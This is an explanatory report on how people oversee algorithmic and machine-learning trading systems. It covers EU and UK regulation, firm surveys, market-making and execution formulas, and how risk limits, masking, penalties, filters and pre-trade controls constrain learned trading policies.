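# Human oversight of AI trading and execution systems in volatile markets

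## What do AI trading systems decide, and what is left to people?

In algorithmic trading, a computer determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, rather than only routing the order to an exchange. Banks, brokers, investment funds and specialised trading firms all use it. The Dutch financial markets regulator, AFM (2023), put the algorithmic share of transactions on the country's capital markets at 74%. Firms from outside the Netherlands, mostly German, Irish, French, British and Spanish, made the majority of those trades, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes market watch on algorithmic trading* (2023), so the figure reflects European practice more than specifically Dutch practice.

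Some trading programs follow rules that a person wrote. Others use machine learning, so part of their behaviour comes from fitting a model to past data. In both cases people choose the program's purpose, set its limits, watch it and can stop it. How much judgement they exercise depends on what the program decides, and even an ordinary sale of shares involves several decisions.

### One sale, from the order book up

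Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares in one company. The exchange keeps an order book, an electronic list of the offers to buy and to sell that have not yet found a counterpart. With invented numbers, the top of the book might look like this:

| Shares wanted | Bid | Ask | Shares offered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 20.00 | 20.02 | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | 19.99 | 20.03 | 6,000 |
| 8,000 | 19.98 | 20.04 | 7,000 |
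| 9,000 | 19.97 | 20.05 | 10,000 |

A bid is a price at which someone will buy, and an ask is a price at which someone will sell. Many bids and asks come from market makers, firms that continuously quote both. A market maker makes its money from the spread, the gap between its bid and its ask. Buying at 20.00 and selling at 20.02 earns it two cents a share, provided the price does not move in between. A market maker that has bought more than it wants to hold can lower both quotes slightly, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers. Traders call this shift the skew, and firms compute both the skew and the spread by formula.

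If the fund sold 25,000 shares at once, it would use up every bid in the table. The first 3,000 shares would sell for 20.00 and the last 9,000 for only 19.97, an average of about 19.98 across the whole sale. The best remaining bid would be even lower. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and this book has too little of it for the fund, which holds twenty times as many shares as the visible buyers want.

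New bids arrive all day, so a fund selling a large number of shares usually waits for them. The fund gives its broker one large order, the parent order, and an execution algorithm splits it into small child orders, which it sends out over time and across several trading venues. If the algorithm sends a thousand child orders of 500 shares each over a session of eight and a half hours, it sends about one every 30 seconds.

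Volatility makes execution harder. When prices jump, a market maker that bids 20.00 may be buying from someone who already knows that the next price is 19.80. Market makers therefore widen their spreads and quote for fewer shares, so a 500-share order that didn't move the price in the morning may now push it down. Waiting is also riskier, because the price may fall a long way before the last child order goes out. A person or the system has to choose, perhaps within seconds, between selling into a thin order book and holding a falling share.

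### From the decision to sell to the choice of venue

That choice is one of several made in sequence. The fund first decides whether to sell, and then how much. The next decision is how fast to sell. A common method aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of the day's trades with larger trades counting for more. If a tenth of the day's volume usually trades in the first half hour, a VWAP algorithm tries to sell 50,000 of the 500,000 shares by then. The algorithm then prices each child order. It can ask for 20.02 and wait for a buyer, or accept 20.00 and sell immediately. It also picks a venue, and if the order finds no buyer, the algorithm must leave it in place, reprice it or cancel it.

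These decisions are made faster further down the chain. A committee can spend a week deciding whether to sell, while repricing a child order takes a fraction of a second. A market maker makes nearly all of its decisions quickly, because its quotes are standing offers that go stale whenever the market moves.

The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes execution algorithms from trading algorithms. An execution algorithm carries out a sale that a person or a separate model has already decided on. A trading algorithm also makes the investment decision, either because someone programmed it to trade in a given situation or because a model finds the opportunity. The pension fund in the example uses an execution algorithm, while quantitative hedge funds and proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, rely on trading algorithms.

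### Three ways to share the work

In the most cautious arrangement, known as a human in the loop, the system recommends trades and a trader approves them. For example, the fund's software proposes selling 40,000 shares over the next hour at no less than 19.90, and sells nothing until the trader approves. This works for parent orders, which arrive slowly enough for someone to think about them. But child orders can arrive every 30 seconds for a single stock, so a trader approving each one would do little else and would have no time to check whether any were wrong. In practice, the trader therefore approves a package, and the computer fills in the details afterwards.

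Most execution fits a looser arrangement, in which the system acts within a risk band while a trader watches. A risk band is the range, set by people, within which an algorithm may vary a quantity such as its spread, skew, position or trading pace. For example, the trader might set the algorithm to make up between 5% and 15% of the market's volume and never sell below 19.50. The algorithm can speed up or slow down within those limits without the trader's approval. A trader in this role, who can tighten the band or halt the program, is called a human on the loop.

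A system can also act alone, choosing, sizing and sending trades with nobody following along. Even then, its orders must pass pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks applied before an order leaves the firm. A trader may override some of these (soft blocks) but not others (hard blocks). RTS 6, the EU technical standard on how firms must organise and control algorithmic trading, also requires firms to monitor that trading in real time, so a regulated European firm cannot lawfully leave an algorithm entirely unwatched. At such a firm, a system can act "alone" only in the sense that people made all their decisions earlier, when they chose its objective and limits.

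A single sale can involve all three arrangements. A portfolio manager approves a model's recommendation to sell, an execution algorithm works within its band, and a router picks the venue for each child order without human review. Whether a firm keeps a human in the loop therefore depends on the step. The line between monitored and unmonitored trading is also unclear, because a trader in charge of twenty algorithms is formally on the loop regardless of how much of their activity the trader sees.

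### A learned forecast or a learned action

Where machine learning enters the chain matters as much as where the person stands. The AFM explains the difference with a very small trading program that sends a buy order if the price is forecast to be higher one second from now. The forecast could come from a rule written by experienced traders, for instance that a share which has risen more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising, or from a model trained on past data. In both versions, the same line of code, written by a person, turns the forecast into an order. The AFM calls the version that uses a trained model implicitly based on machine learning.

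In the explicit kind, the model picks the action. It usually learns to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation or a real market and comes to favour those that have served an objective such as profit or a low cost of execution. The AFM gives the example of a market maker whose model can place a bid at any of a hundred price levels. In training, bidding at the fifth-best level contributed most to profitable runs when the order book looked as it does now, so the model bids at that level. The programmers set the objective and the list of permitted actions, but they do not know in advance which action the model will take.

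In 2022 the AFM surveyed and interviewed four firms that it describes as major proprietary traders. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component, almost all of it of the implicit kind. The models predicted an instrument's price, often over very short horizons, and the programs sent, changed or cancelled orders based on those predictions. The models ranged from simple regressions to neural networks and used hundreds or even thousands of inputs, most of them from the order book, including the recent price trend, volatility, the quantity on display, and the imbalance between buyers and sellers (in the table above, 25,000 shares wanted against 27,000 offered). In options trading, firms used machine learning less to predict prices and more to calibrate quantities such as volatility, which they then used in trading. The permitted actions were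 few and hard-coded. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, though most thought it might become promising.

This is good evidence about quoting, since the firms were mainly market makers and arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between related instruments. But it is old and narrow, and the AFM called the findings a snapshot and warned against applying them to high-frequency trading in general.

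Regulators' accounts of AI in execution are vaguer. AFM (2026) listed more intelligent execution of orders among the benefits that AI brings to capital markets, alongside faster analysis and lower costs. There is even less evidence that firms use AI to forecast liquidity. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, counts detecting hidden liquidity and adjusting orders to it among the activities that make trading algorithmic. This shows that firms automate the task, but not how often a learned model makes the forecast.

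The AFM also ran into a wording problem that affects every later survey. A firm may answer no when asked whether it uses machine learning in its trading, but yes when asked whether its algorithms use a learned model's output to set a price or a volatility. Both answers can be honest, because the model produces a number and a conventional program does the trading.

### When approval does not count

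MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". A firm whose traders approve every order could argue that its human intervention is more than limited and that it therefore falls outside the rules.

ESMA closed the exit in February 2026. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a trader's authorisation does not undo the fact that a computer set the timing, the price, the quantity, or the decision to place the order at all. One such parameter is enough. A tool that merely tells a trader about an opportunity stays outside, on condition that the execution is not algorithmic either. Applied to the pension fund, the reading sorts cases like this:

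| What the computer does | What the person does | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the share as overpriced | Chooses size, price and timing, and enters the order by hand | No |
| Flags the share as overpriced | Decides to sell and passes the order to a VWAP algorithm | Yes |
| Proposes a complete order | Checks and approves it | Yes |
| Forwards a finished order to a venue | Sets every other parameter | No |
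| Picks venues and slices the order | Sets the total size | Yes |

The first two rows contain the same piece of AI, but whether it counts as algorithmic trading depends on how its output is used. If the forecast feeds straight into another program, ESMA treats the forecasting as part of the algorithmic trading, even though it never handles an order. The human-in-the-loop arrangement therefore gives no exemption whenever the system proposes more than an idea.

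Applying the same standard to orders that a person approves seems right on the merits. An approver who sees a finished order is checking a price the computer chose, and if that price is wrong, the order endangers the market whether or not a person clicked. Exempting approved orders would also reward firms for adding a click that nobody takes seriously. A fair complaint is that a small firm whose software suggests a price, and whose traders actually think about each suggestion, comes under the same standard of testing, pre-trade controls and annual self-assessment as a firm that sends thousands of orders a second. ESMA's answer is proportionality, which lets a firm with simple algorithms test less than a firm with complex ones.

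The briefing is not binding, and ESMA (2026) describes it as a tool for aligning national supervisors with each other. But the AFM announced that it would follow the briefing's themes when asking a number of investment firms and banks for their self-assessments in the third quarter of 2026.

### How much firms hand over

The most recent broad figures come from the United Kingdom. On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, which had more detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents. An AI agent, in the strict sense, is an AI system that plans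 and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without approval of each step.

The survey used the word more loosely, as the breakdown makes plain. Firms could report several kinds of use:

| Use of agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---:|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

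Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, even including plans for the coming year.

The figures include insurers and retail banks as well as investment firms, so an agent in the table may well be summarising claims or writing code, and the percentages don't show trading desks separately. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the firms that took part rather than the whole sector, and that the rise from 75% should be interpreted cautiously because both the respondents and the questions changed. The percentages also count each firm once, whatever its size, although ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

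The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), a survey of 323 firms, found that 53% used AI or planned to within a year. Among proprietary traders, the share was 72%. Both figures include AI used for any purpose, not just trading.

The British and Dutch surveys cover different kinds of software. In the Dutch figures from 2023, algorithms make three quarters of the trades, while fewer than one in ten firms in the British survey expect to let an agent execute one. The programs that already make millions of trades are specialised, with a short list of hard-coded actions. The agents in the British survey are mostly general-purpose systems that firms have brought in for office work and coding.

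The same distinction applies to a claim that circulated in November 2026. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. The Vietnamese version, Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, makes the narrower claim that the four firms bar their AI *agents* from making trading decisions on their own. Both accounts are second-hand. The narrower one is easier to believe, and if it is right, the firms' ordinary algorithms could still use learned price forecasts.

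Agents were less common in Hong Kong, where the securities regulator, the SFC, surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that 30% of these were using agents, some of them in trading-related activities, and another 25% were running pilots.

Neither firms nor supervisors expect a person to approve everything these systems do. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers meetings with regulated banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that agents strain the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Similarly, the SFC does not require human approval of every output or action. It wants clear objectives, defined limits on what a system may access and do, and a working means of intervention, all in proportion to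 the system's powers and possible impact.

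## How does an algorithm choose its quotes and its pace, and where do limits bind?

A limit on an algorithm restricts a number that the algorithm calculates, so how well the limit works depends on the calculation. The usual starting points are two published formulas, one for a market maker's bid and ask and one for the pace of a large sale. Trading firms keep their own versions secret, and those probably differ a lot in detail. But the published formulas show which inputs change quotes and pace when a market turns volatile, and that is enough to see where some obvious limits fail.

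### Quotes that depend on the position

*High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) describes a market maker that quotes for one share at a time until a fixed closing time. The price follows a random walk with no trend, so the market maker has no forecast of its direction. The market maker's risk comes from its inventory, the number of shares it holds, which is negative if it has sold shares it did not own.

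The calculation has two steps. The market maker first works out a reservation price, which is what a share is worth to it given what it already holds:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best ask, and q is the inventory. Volatility, σ, is the typical size of a price move over one unit of time, and T − t is the time left until the close. Risk aversion, γ, is chosen by people, and a higher value means giving up more expected profit for less uncertainty. If the market maker holds shares, r lies below the mid-price, because every share it owns adds to the loss if the price falls. It is then willing to sell at a discount and reluctant to buy more.

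The second step sets the total spread, which the market maker centres on r:

spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

The first term compensates for risk. The second balances the higher profit per trade from a wider quote against the fewer trades it attracts. In the model, a quote at distance δ from the mid-price trades at the rate A·e^(−kδ), where A is the rate at zero distance and k measures how fast the rate falls as the quote moves away. Inventory shifts the centre of the two quotes by qγσ²(T − t), which is the skew, but does not affect the spread.

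Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations at each of three levels of risk aversion, comparing their market maker with one that used the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price.

| Risk aversion γ | Centre of the quotes | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit | Standard deviation of final inventory |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | Reservation price | 68.6 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
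| 0.01 | Mid-price | 68.8 | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | Reservation price | 65.0 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | Mid-price | 68.4 | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| 1 | Reservation price | 31.4 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | Mid-price | 44.0 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

At γ = 0.1, the skew reduces profit by about 5% and roughly halves its variability, which most firms would accept. At γ = 1, the market maker takes very little risk but earns less than half as much as at the lower settings.

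### What a cap on the spread leaves open

In the middle setting from those simulations, s = 100, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and one unit of time is left. If the market maker holds three shares and σ = 2, the skew is 3 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.20, so the reservation price is 98.80. The spread is 0.40 + 1.29 = 1.69. If volatility triples, the skew and the risk term in the spread both grow ninefold because they are proportional to σ².

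Suppose people have set a risk band under which the spread may not exceed 3.00:

| Situation | Reservation price | Spread | Bid | Ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| σ = 2 | 98.80 | 1.69 | 97.95 | 99.65 |
| σ = 6 | 89.20 | 4.89 | 86.75 | 91.65 |
| σ = 6, spread capped at 3.00 | 89.20 | 3.00 | 87.70 | 90.70 |
| σ = 6, spread capped at 3.00 and skew at 1.50 | 98.50 | 3.00 | 97.00 | 100.00 |

In the third row, the spread is within its band, but the market maker is offering shares at 90.70 when the mid-price is 100. The cap makes the ask about 0.95 worse, because narrowing the spread around the same centre lowers the ask. Without a skew limit, a spread band therefore does not stop the system from offering shares far below the mid-price. The ask stays at or above the mid-price only if the skew is no more than half the spread, as in the last row.

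On a real exchange, an offer at 90.70 would trade immediately with the best bids instead of resting in the order book. A small order would still get a price near 100, but a large order in a thin book could sell all the way down to 90.70. A price collar, a pre-trade control that rejects orders priced too far from a reference price, might block such an order, but the firm would then be relying on its last check to compensate for a badly designed band.

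How alarming is the example, though? The 10.80 skew comes from an approximation that values the three shares as if the market maker were stuck with them until the close. Guéant, Lehalle and Fernandez-Tapia (2011), in *Dealing with the Inventory Risk*, added explicit inventory limits to the model and proved that their solution is optimal, a step missing from the original paper. In the long-run version of their formula, which Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, use as a benchmark, the skew for each share held is

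√[ (σ²γ / 2kA) · (1 + γ/k)^(1 + k/γ) ]

This version accounts for how quickly the market maker can trade out of a position. With A = 140, the value in the 2008 simulations, the skew for three shares is only 0.16 at σ = 2 and 0.47 at σ = 6. Tripling volatility triples the skew instead of multiplying it by nine.

For the same market and the same position, two credible formulas produce skews that differ by a factor of more than twenty. A firm that limits only the spread leaves the skew to whichever formula its programmers picked. The milder formula isn't safe under all conditions either, because its skew grows as incoming orders become rarer (a smaller A). A limit on the skew covers both cases.

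Another reason for a limit is that a market maker's inventory rule can create some of the risk it is meant to control. According to *Performative Market Making* (2025), the rule can itself influence the price, even when the market maker has no view on which way the price will move.

### At the edge of the band

When the formula's result falls outside the band, the software needs a rule for what to do next. The simplest is to hold the quote at the limit. The market maker then keeps quoting, but at a price that is too generous according to its own model. With no inventory and σ = 6, the formula puts each quote 2.45 from the mid-price, while the capped spread puts it at 1.50. By the model's trading rate, e^(−kδ), the capped quotes trade about four times as often. The market maker therefore makes many more trades on worse terms, at a time when the other side is more likely to have information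 it lacks.

Cutting the size of the quotes limits the damage from each trade. It also cuts income, and if the firm shrinks both quotes, it takes longer to unwind its existing position. Shrinking only the quote that adds to the position avoids that delay. Moret and Lillo's market maker goes further, dropping its bid entirely when its inventory reaches the upper limit and its ask when inventory reaches the lower limit.

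An alert brings in a trader's judgement, which may help a lot if the cause is a news story that the model cannot read. But the quotes stay live while the trader reads the alert, so the firm still needs one of the other rules to control what the program does in the meantime.

Withdrawing both quotes stops new losses from trading, but the market maker earns nothing and keeps a position whose value is still moving. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, tested this option in simulation by training market makers against an opponent that set the price trend and order flow to hurt them. Some market makers had to quote all the time, some could decline to quote, and others could also quote on one side only. Being able to decline improved returns, or returns relative to risk. The market makers used the option sparingly, and in some cases still quoted 99.9% of the time.

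Exchanges let market makers stop quoting some of the time. Wang and colleagues cite a London Stock Exchange rule requiring registered market makers to quote for at least 90% of continuous trading. Deutsche Börse required 50% of daily trading hours, averaged over a month, and lifted the duty in exceptional circumstances.

The experiment is weaker evidence for volatile markets than it looks, because the researchers fixed volatility at 2 throughout. It also had only one market maker, so withdrawing quotes harmed no one else. In a real market, other traders can no longer use a quote once a firm withdraws it, and many firms may reach the edge of their bands in the same minute. For a firm that holds a position, keeping only the quote that reduces it seems a better default than withdrawing both.

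### Measuring liquidity while it changes

The formulas need live estimates of how much the market can absorb. *TT-DAC-PS* (Zaznov, Badii and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learned execution, sets out the standard measures. In the pension fund's order book from earlier, the spread is two cents. Depth, the quantity available at the best bid and best ask, is 3,000 + 4,000 = 7,000 shares. Imbalance is the bid quantity minus the ask quantity, divided by their sum. It is −1,000/7,000, or about −0.14, which indicates slightly more selling interest than buying interest.

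Price impact measures how much a trade of a given size moves the price. For the sale of 25,000 shares at once, it was nearly three cents a share, measured from the mid-price of 20.01. Price impact can be high even when the spread is narrow. If the spread is two cents but only 200 shares are behind each quote, a program that monitors only the spread will not detect the lack of depth.

Liquidity enters the quoting formula through k. Avellaneda and Stoikov derived k from two regularities in market data: very large orders become rarer with size at a predictable rate, and an order moves the price roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. If the book thins until the same order moves the price twice as far, k halves. In the worked example, that raises the second term of the spread from 1.29 to 2.50 with volatility unchanged, but the skew in the 2008 model does not depend on k.

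To estimate k, Moret and Lillo placed test orders at various distances from the mid-price in a simulated market and watched each for a fixed time. They then divided the number of trades by the total waiting time and fitted a curve across the distances. The estimate depended on how long they watched, because the market moved over longer windows and a quote's original distance mattered less. The time interval also affects volatility estimates. Much of the price movement over very short intervals is noise, so they measured volatility over longer ones.

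Both estimates are averages of the recent past, so they lag after a sudden change. Cleaning the data can delay them further. Zaznov and colleagues remove brief outliers from prices and cap unusual volumes so that a faulty record does not provoke a large trade. This is sensible, but the first trades of a real crash can look just like faulty records. A firm that uses such a filter should count what it discards, because a burst of discarded prices is a warning.

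Some designs tie the size of each order to the order book. In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025), an execution program chooses what fraction to take of the quantity on offer at the best price, up to all of it. In the pension fund's book, the equivalent limit would be 3,000 shares at a time. The limit shrinks when the book thins, without anyone having to update a parameter.

### The pace of a large sale

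The pension fund has to weigh the cost of selling fast against the risk of waiting. Almgren and Chriss (1999) expressed this trade-off as a formula in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*.

They measure cost as implementation shortfall, the gap between what the shares were worth when the fund decided to sell and what it received. The formula picks the schedule that minimises the expected shortfall plus λ times its variance. Like γ in the quoting model, λ is a measure of risk aversion that people choose. If the fund starts with X shares and has until time T, the number it still holds at time t is

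X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), where κ ≈ √(λσ²/η)

The function sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 is nearly linear for small x and climbs steeply for large x, so a small κT gives nearly even selling and a large κT concentrates sales at the start. The symbol η measures how much the price falls for each extra unit of selling rate, an effect that fades once the selling stops. Sales may also lower the price permanently, but in this model that loss is nearly the same for every schedule, so it barely affects the choice.

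If κT = 1, the fund sells 56% of its shares in the first half of the period. When the market changes partway through planning, the answers change like this:

| Change in the market | κT | Sold in the first half |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 56% |
| Volatility σ triples | 3 | 79% |
| Impact cost η quadruples | 0.5 | 52% |
| σ triples and η quadruples | 1.5 | 61% |
| σ triples and η rises ninefold | 1 | 56% |

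When volatility (σ) rises, impact cost (η) tends to rise too, because market makers pull back when prices jump. Higher volatility is a reason to trade faster, but higher impact cost is a reason to trade slower. A program that updates σ every minute but keeps last month's η will therefore speed up just as orders leave the book. This mistake is easy to make because a price feed is enough to calculate volatility, while Almgren and Chriss warn that η is hard to estimate.

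Their rule of thumb is that trading at 1% of daily volume moves the price by one bid-ask spread. The rule is crude, but both inputs are visible during the day. η doubles if the spread doubles.

In their worked example, an investor has five days to sell a million shares of a $50 stock that typically trades five million shares a day. With their parameters, κT is about 3, so the investor sells roughly 45% of the shares on the first day. That is about 9% of the usual daily volume, compared with 4% if the investor sold the same number each day.

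Under the model's assumptions, the best schedule is fixed before the first trade, and price moves are no reason to change it. This holds only while volatility (σ) and temporary price impact (η) stay constant. Almgren and Chriss recommend actively watching the market and reacting quickly to unexpected events, so the formula depends on someone to notice when its inputs are wrong.

Guéant, Lasry and Pu (2014), in *A convex duality method for optimal liquidation with participation constraints*, describe most execution algorithms as having two layers. The upper layer sets the schedule, making a decision every five or ten minutes, and the lower layer looks for buyers across venues. A person can realistically oversee decisions in the upper layer.

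### When a volume cap takes over

Brokers commonly cap the algorithm's share of market volume. Guéant and colleagues worked out how a cap changes the best schedule. The program sells at the formula's rate when that rate is below the cap, and at the cap otherwise. If market volume is steady, the holding falls in a straight line for as long as the cap binds.

Suppose the pension fund is selling its 500,000 shares on a day when five million shares trade at an even pace, with κT = 3 and a cap of 15% of market volume. The fund would start at about 30% without the cap. Instead, it sells at 15% for roughly the first three hours of an eight-and-a-half-hour session and then gradually slows. Halfway through the day it has sold 71% of its shares instead of 79%. During the first three hours the cap sets the pace, and changes in volatility don't affect it unless they are large enough to bring the formula's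 rate below 15%.

Guéant and colleagues assume that the sale can be finished under the cap. If only three million shares trade that day, the 15% cap allows the fund to sell 450,000, leaving 50,000 unsold. The fund and its broker should agree before trading starts whether to exceed the cap or extend the deadline in that case. For a fund that is selling to reduce its risk, an unfinished sale may be worse than an expensive one. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of the field, likewise says that a learned policy's lower average cost may not excuse occasional failures to complete.

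A surge in volume creates the opposite problem. When frightened holders sell to one another, volume can triple while the number of willing buyers shrinks, and a cap of 15% of volume then allows three times as many shares to be sold per minute. A large sell algorithm paced by volume was involved in the American market crash of May 2010. Volume is a poor measure of liquidity in a panic, so a volume cap needs a second limit alongside it, such as a minimum price or a limit tied to market depth.

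The same weakness affects programs that trade a constant share of volume. *Execution and block trade pricing with optimal constant rate of participation* (2012) shows that exactly one such rate is best when volume is steady and cost functions are standard, but that rate offers no protection when volume becomes unsteady.

### Replacing the formula with a learned policy

Both formulas assume a well-behaved random walk and a fixed relationship between quotes and trades. Reinforcement learning pursues the same objective without the formula. Programmers express the objective as a reward for each action, and training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state of the market. In *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs trained on the Almgren–Chriss problem learned schedules that ranged from selling at a constant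 rate, when risk did not matter, to selling everything immediately, when risk aversion was extreme. The formula gives the same extremes. In practice, learning is appealing for markets where the formula's assumptions fail.

Nobody can read a neural network's policy. A trader can put σ = 6 into the quoting formula and see the bad ask before it reaches the market. With the network, the trader has to test many states and hope that they include the dangerous ones. Limits outside the network are therefore more important, and researchers impose them in several ways.

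One way to enforce limits is to remove an action from the program's options or block it in certain states, which researchers call masking. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) warns that giving a program a wider choice of actions does not by itself keep it within position or margin limits. It also points out that many trading simulations apply the mask only when the program acts, and not when it estimates the value of its future actions during training. The program may then value a position partly for trades it won't be able to make.

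In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program can place orders for at most a fixed number of lots at each decision, which limits how much its inventory can change per step. Twenty steps in the same direction can still build a position twenty times that limit, so a per-step limit should be paired with a limit on total inventory.

Penalties are softer. The programmers subtract something from the reward when the policy does what they want to discourage, such as holding a large inventory, but the policy will still do it if the expected profit outweighs the penalty. Rules that cap a cost only on average can also still allow the costly action. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the best policy that meets such a rule takes that action half the time, whereas a hard shield would always block it.

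*Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025) relies on penalties, including one for the average size of the worst losses, and tests them only in simulation. It still recommends conservative constraints, external stress tests and a kill switch for any live use. That seems right, because a penalty influences the policy's choices but guarantees nothing about any single order.

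The third method is an outer filter, a separate program that adjusts the policy's proposed trades to fit the limits before they go out. In *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025), the filter restricts the size of each trade and how much it can differ from the previous one. It also records which limits were active and which was tightest. This record may be as valuable to a supervisor as the correction, since a filter that intervenes all day is a sign that the learned policy no longer suits the market. When the filter cannot satisfy all the limits together, it may exceed some of them, incurring a heavy penalty and logging the breach.

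Learning in a live market would be harder still, because a program has to try quotes before it knows their effects. *No-Regret Revenue Maximization in Sequential Market Making Under Inventory Constraints* (2026) explains that the pair of quotes the learner currently estimates to be best may break the inventory constraint. That risk is a good reason to train in a simulator and freeze the policy before it trades.

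### Two experiments with hard limits

Moret and Lillo limited their learned market maker in nearly all of these ways. It could choose from six pairs of quotes, which kept its spread between two ticks narrower and one tick wider than the market's (a tick is the smallest possible price change). The pairs also limited its skew, the difference between the two quotes' distances from the best prices, to one tick. The reward included a penalty that grew with the square of the inventory, with an extra penalty above four units, and the program could not hold more than eight units in either direction.

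The first version of the program trained in a simulated order book where buy and sell orders were equally likely, then was tested on 100 runs in which the balance kept shifting. The share of buy orders ranged from 20% to 80%, and each shift lasted about 60 market orders on average. A second version trained on shifting order flow from the start and was given a running estimate of the flow's direction and a measure of how exposed its own quotes were.

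| Version and test | Average profit, with balanced flow as 100% | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained and tested on balanced flow | 100% | 10% |
| Trained on balanced flow, tested on shifting flow | −39% | 34% |
| Trained and tested on shifting flow | 37% | 11% |

In a run that Moret and Lillo examined closely, the first version of the program repeatedly hit the eight-unit limit, and its losses came while it was there. The limit capped the position as designed, but it could not stop the program from buying into a falling market until it reached the cap. A person who checked only for breaches would have found nothing wrong. Time spent at the limit would have been a much better alarm. A stronger inventory penalty reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

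Retraining helped, but partly because the test resembled the training. The second version's average profit fell by 6.1% when stretches of one-sided flow varied more in length, and by 15.8% when they also tended to continue in the same direction. The short list of actions did not hurt performance. Six pairs of quotes did as well as nine with balanced flow, and better with shifting flow.

The result is a limited guide to real trading because orders in the simulator arrive at random and none comes from a trader who knows more than the market maker. The standard defence against such traders is to widen both quotes, but the six pairs exclude that option. Without such traders in the simulator, the experiment could not show how much a market maker would lose by not having it.

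Zaznov and colleagues studied execution using Nasdaq order-book data for ten American shares. At each step, their learned policy proposes how much to sell, and the software clips the proposal to between zero and 1% of the parent order. At the final step, the software sells everything left, whatever the policy proposes. With every method under the same limits, the learned policy had a lower average shortfall across the ten shares than the Almgren–Chriss schedule, VWAP, equal slices over time and three standard learning methods.

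The cap does not apply to the last step, so if 20% of the order remains, the final sale is twenty times the usual maximum. Zaznov and colleagues designed the reward to discourage delay, and they report that the policy learns to sell earlier. But a policy that slows down when the book is thin would leave its largest order for the worst moment. A trader at a real desk could extend the deadline at that point, but the simulated program can only choose how much to sell now.

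## Who sets the limits, and how are the numbers chosen?

Researchers can choose any limits for an experiment. At a regulated firm, the law determines which limits must exist, and several departments have to agree on the numbers. The right numbers depend on how prices normally behave, so a limit that works on a quiet day may block sensible orders on a volatile one.

### Five checks before an order leaves

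The EU's RTS 6, officially the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), requires investment firms to run five pre-trade controls. Each catches a different kind of mistake:

| Control | What it stops | An error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from a reference price | A misplaced decimal point |
| Maximum order value | An order worth too much money | 500,000 shares entered instead of €500,000 worth |
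| Maximum order volume | An order for too many shares or contracts | An extra zero on an order for a very cheap share |
| Message limit | Too many new orders, changes and cancellations | A program that keeps cancelling and resending its quotes |
| Throttle on repeated execution | A strategy that has run more than a set number of times | A program that repeats a trade it has already done |

When a strategy reaches the throttle's limit, the trading system switches off and stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

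The controls overlap less than they seem to. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the US securities regulator's rule on these controls, gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000 and the wrong one is for fewer shares, so limits on value and volume miss the error, but a price collar catches it.

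Another of the SEC's examples is a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. After two minutes it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is worth only $6,000 and may be priced normally, so the firm needs a check that counts orders or totals their value.

An order can be within a limit on value but over a limit on volume. A million shares at five cents each cost $50,000, which is small for a professional trader but may exceed a week's trading in that stock.

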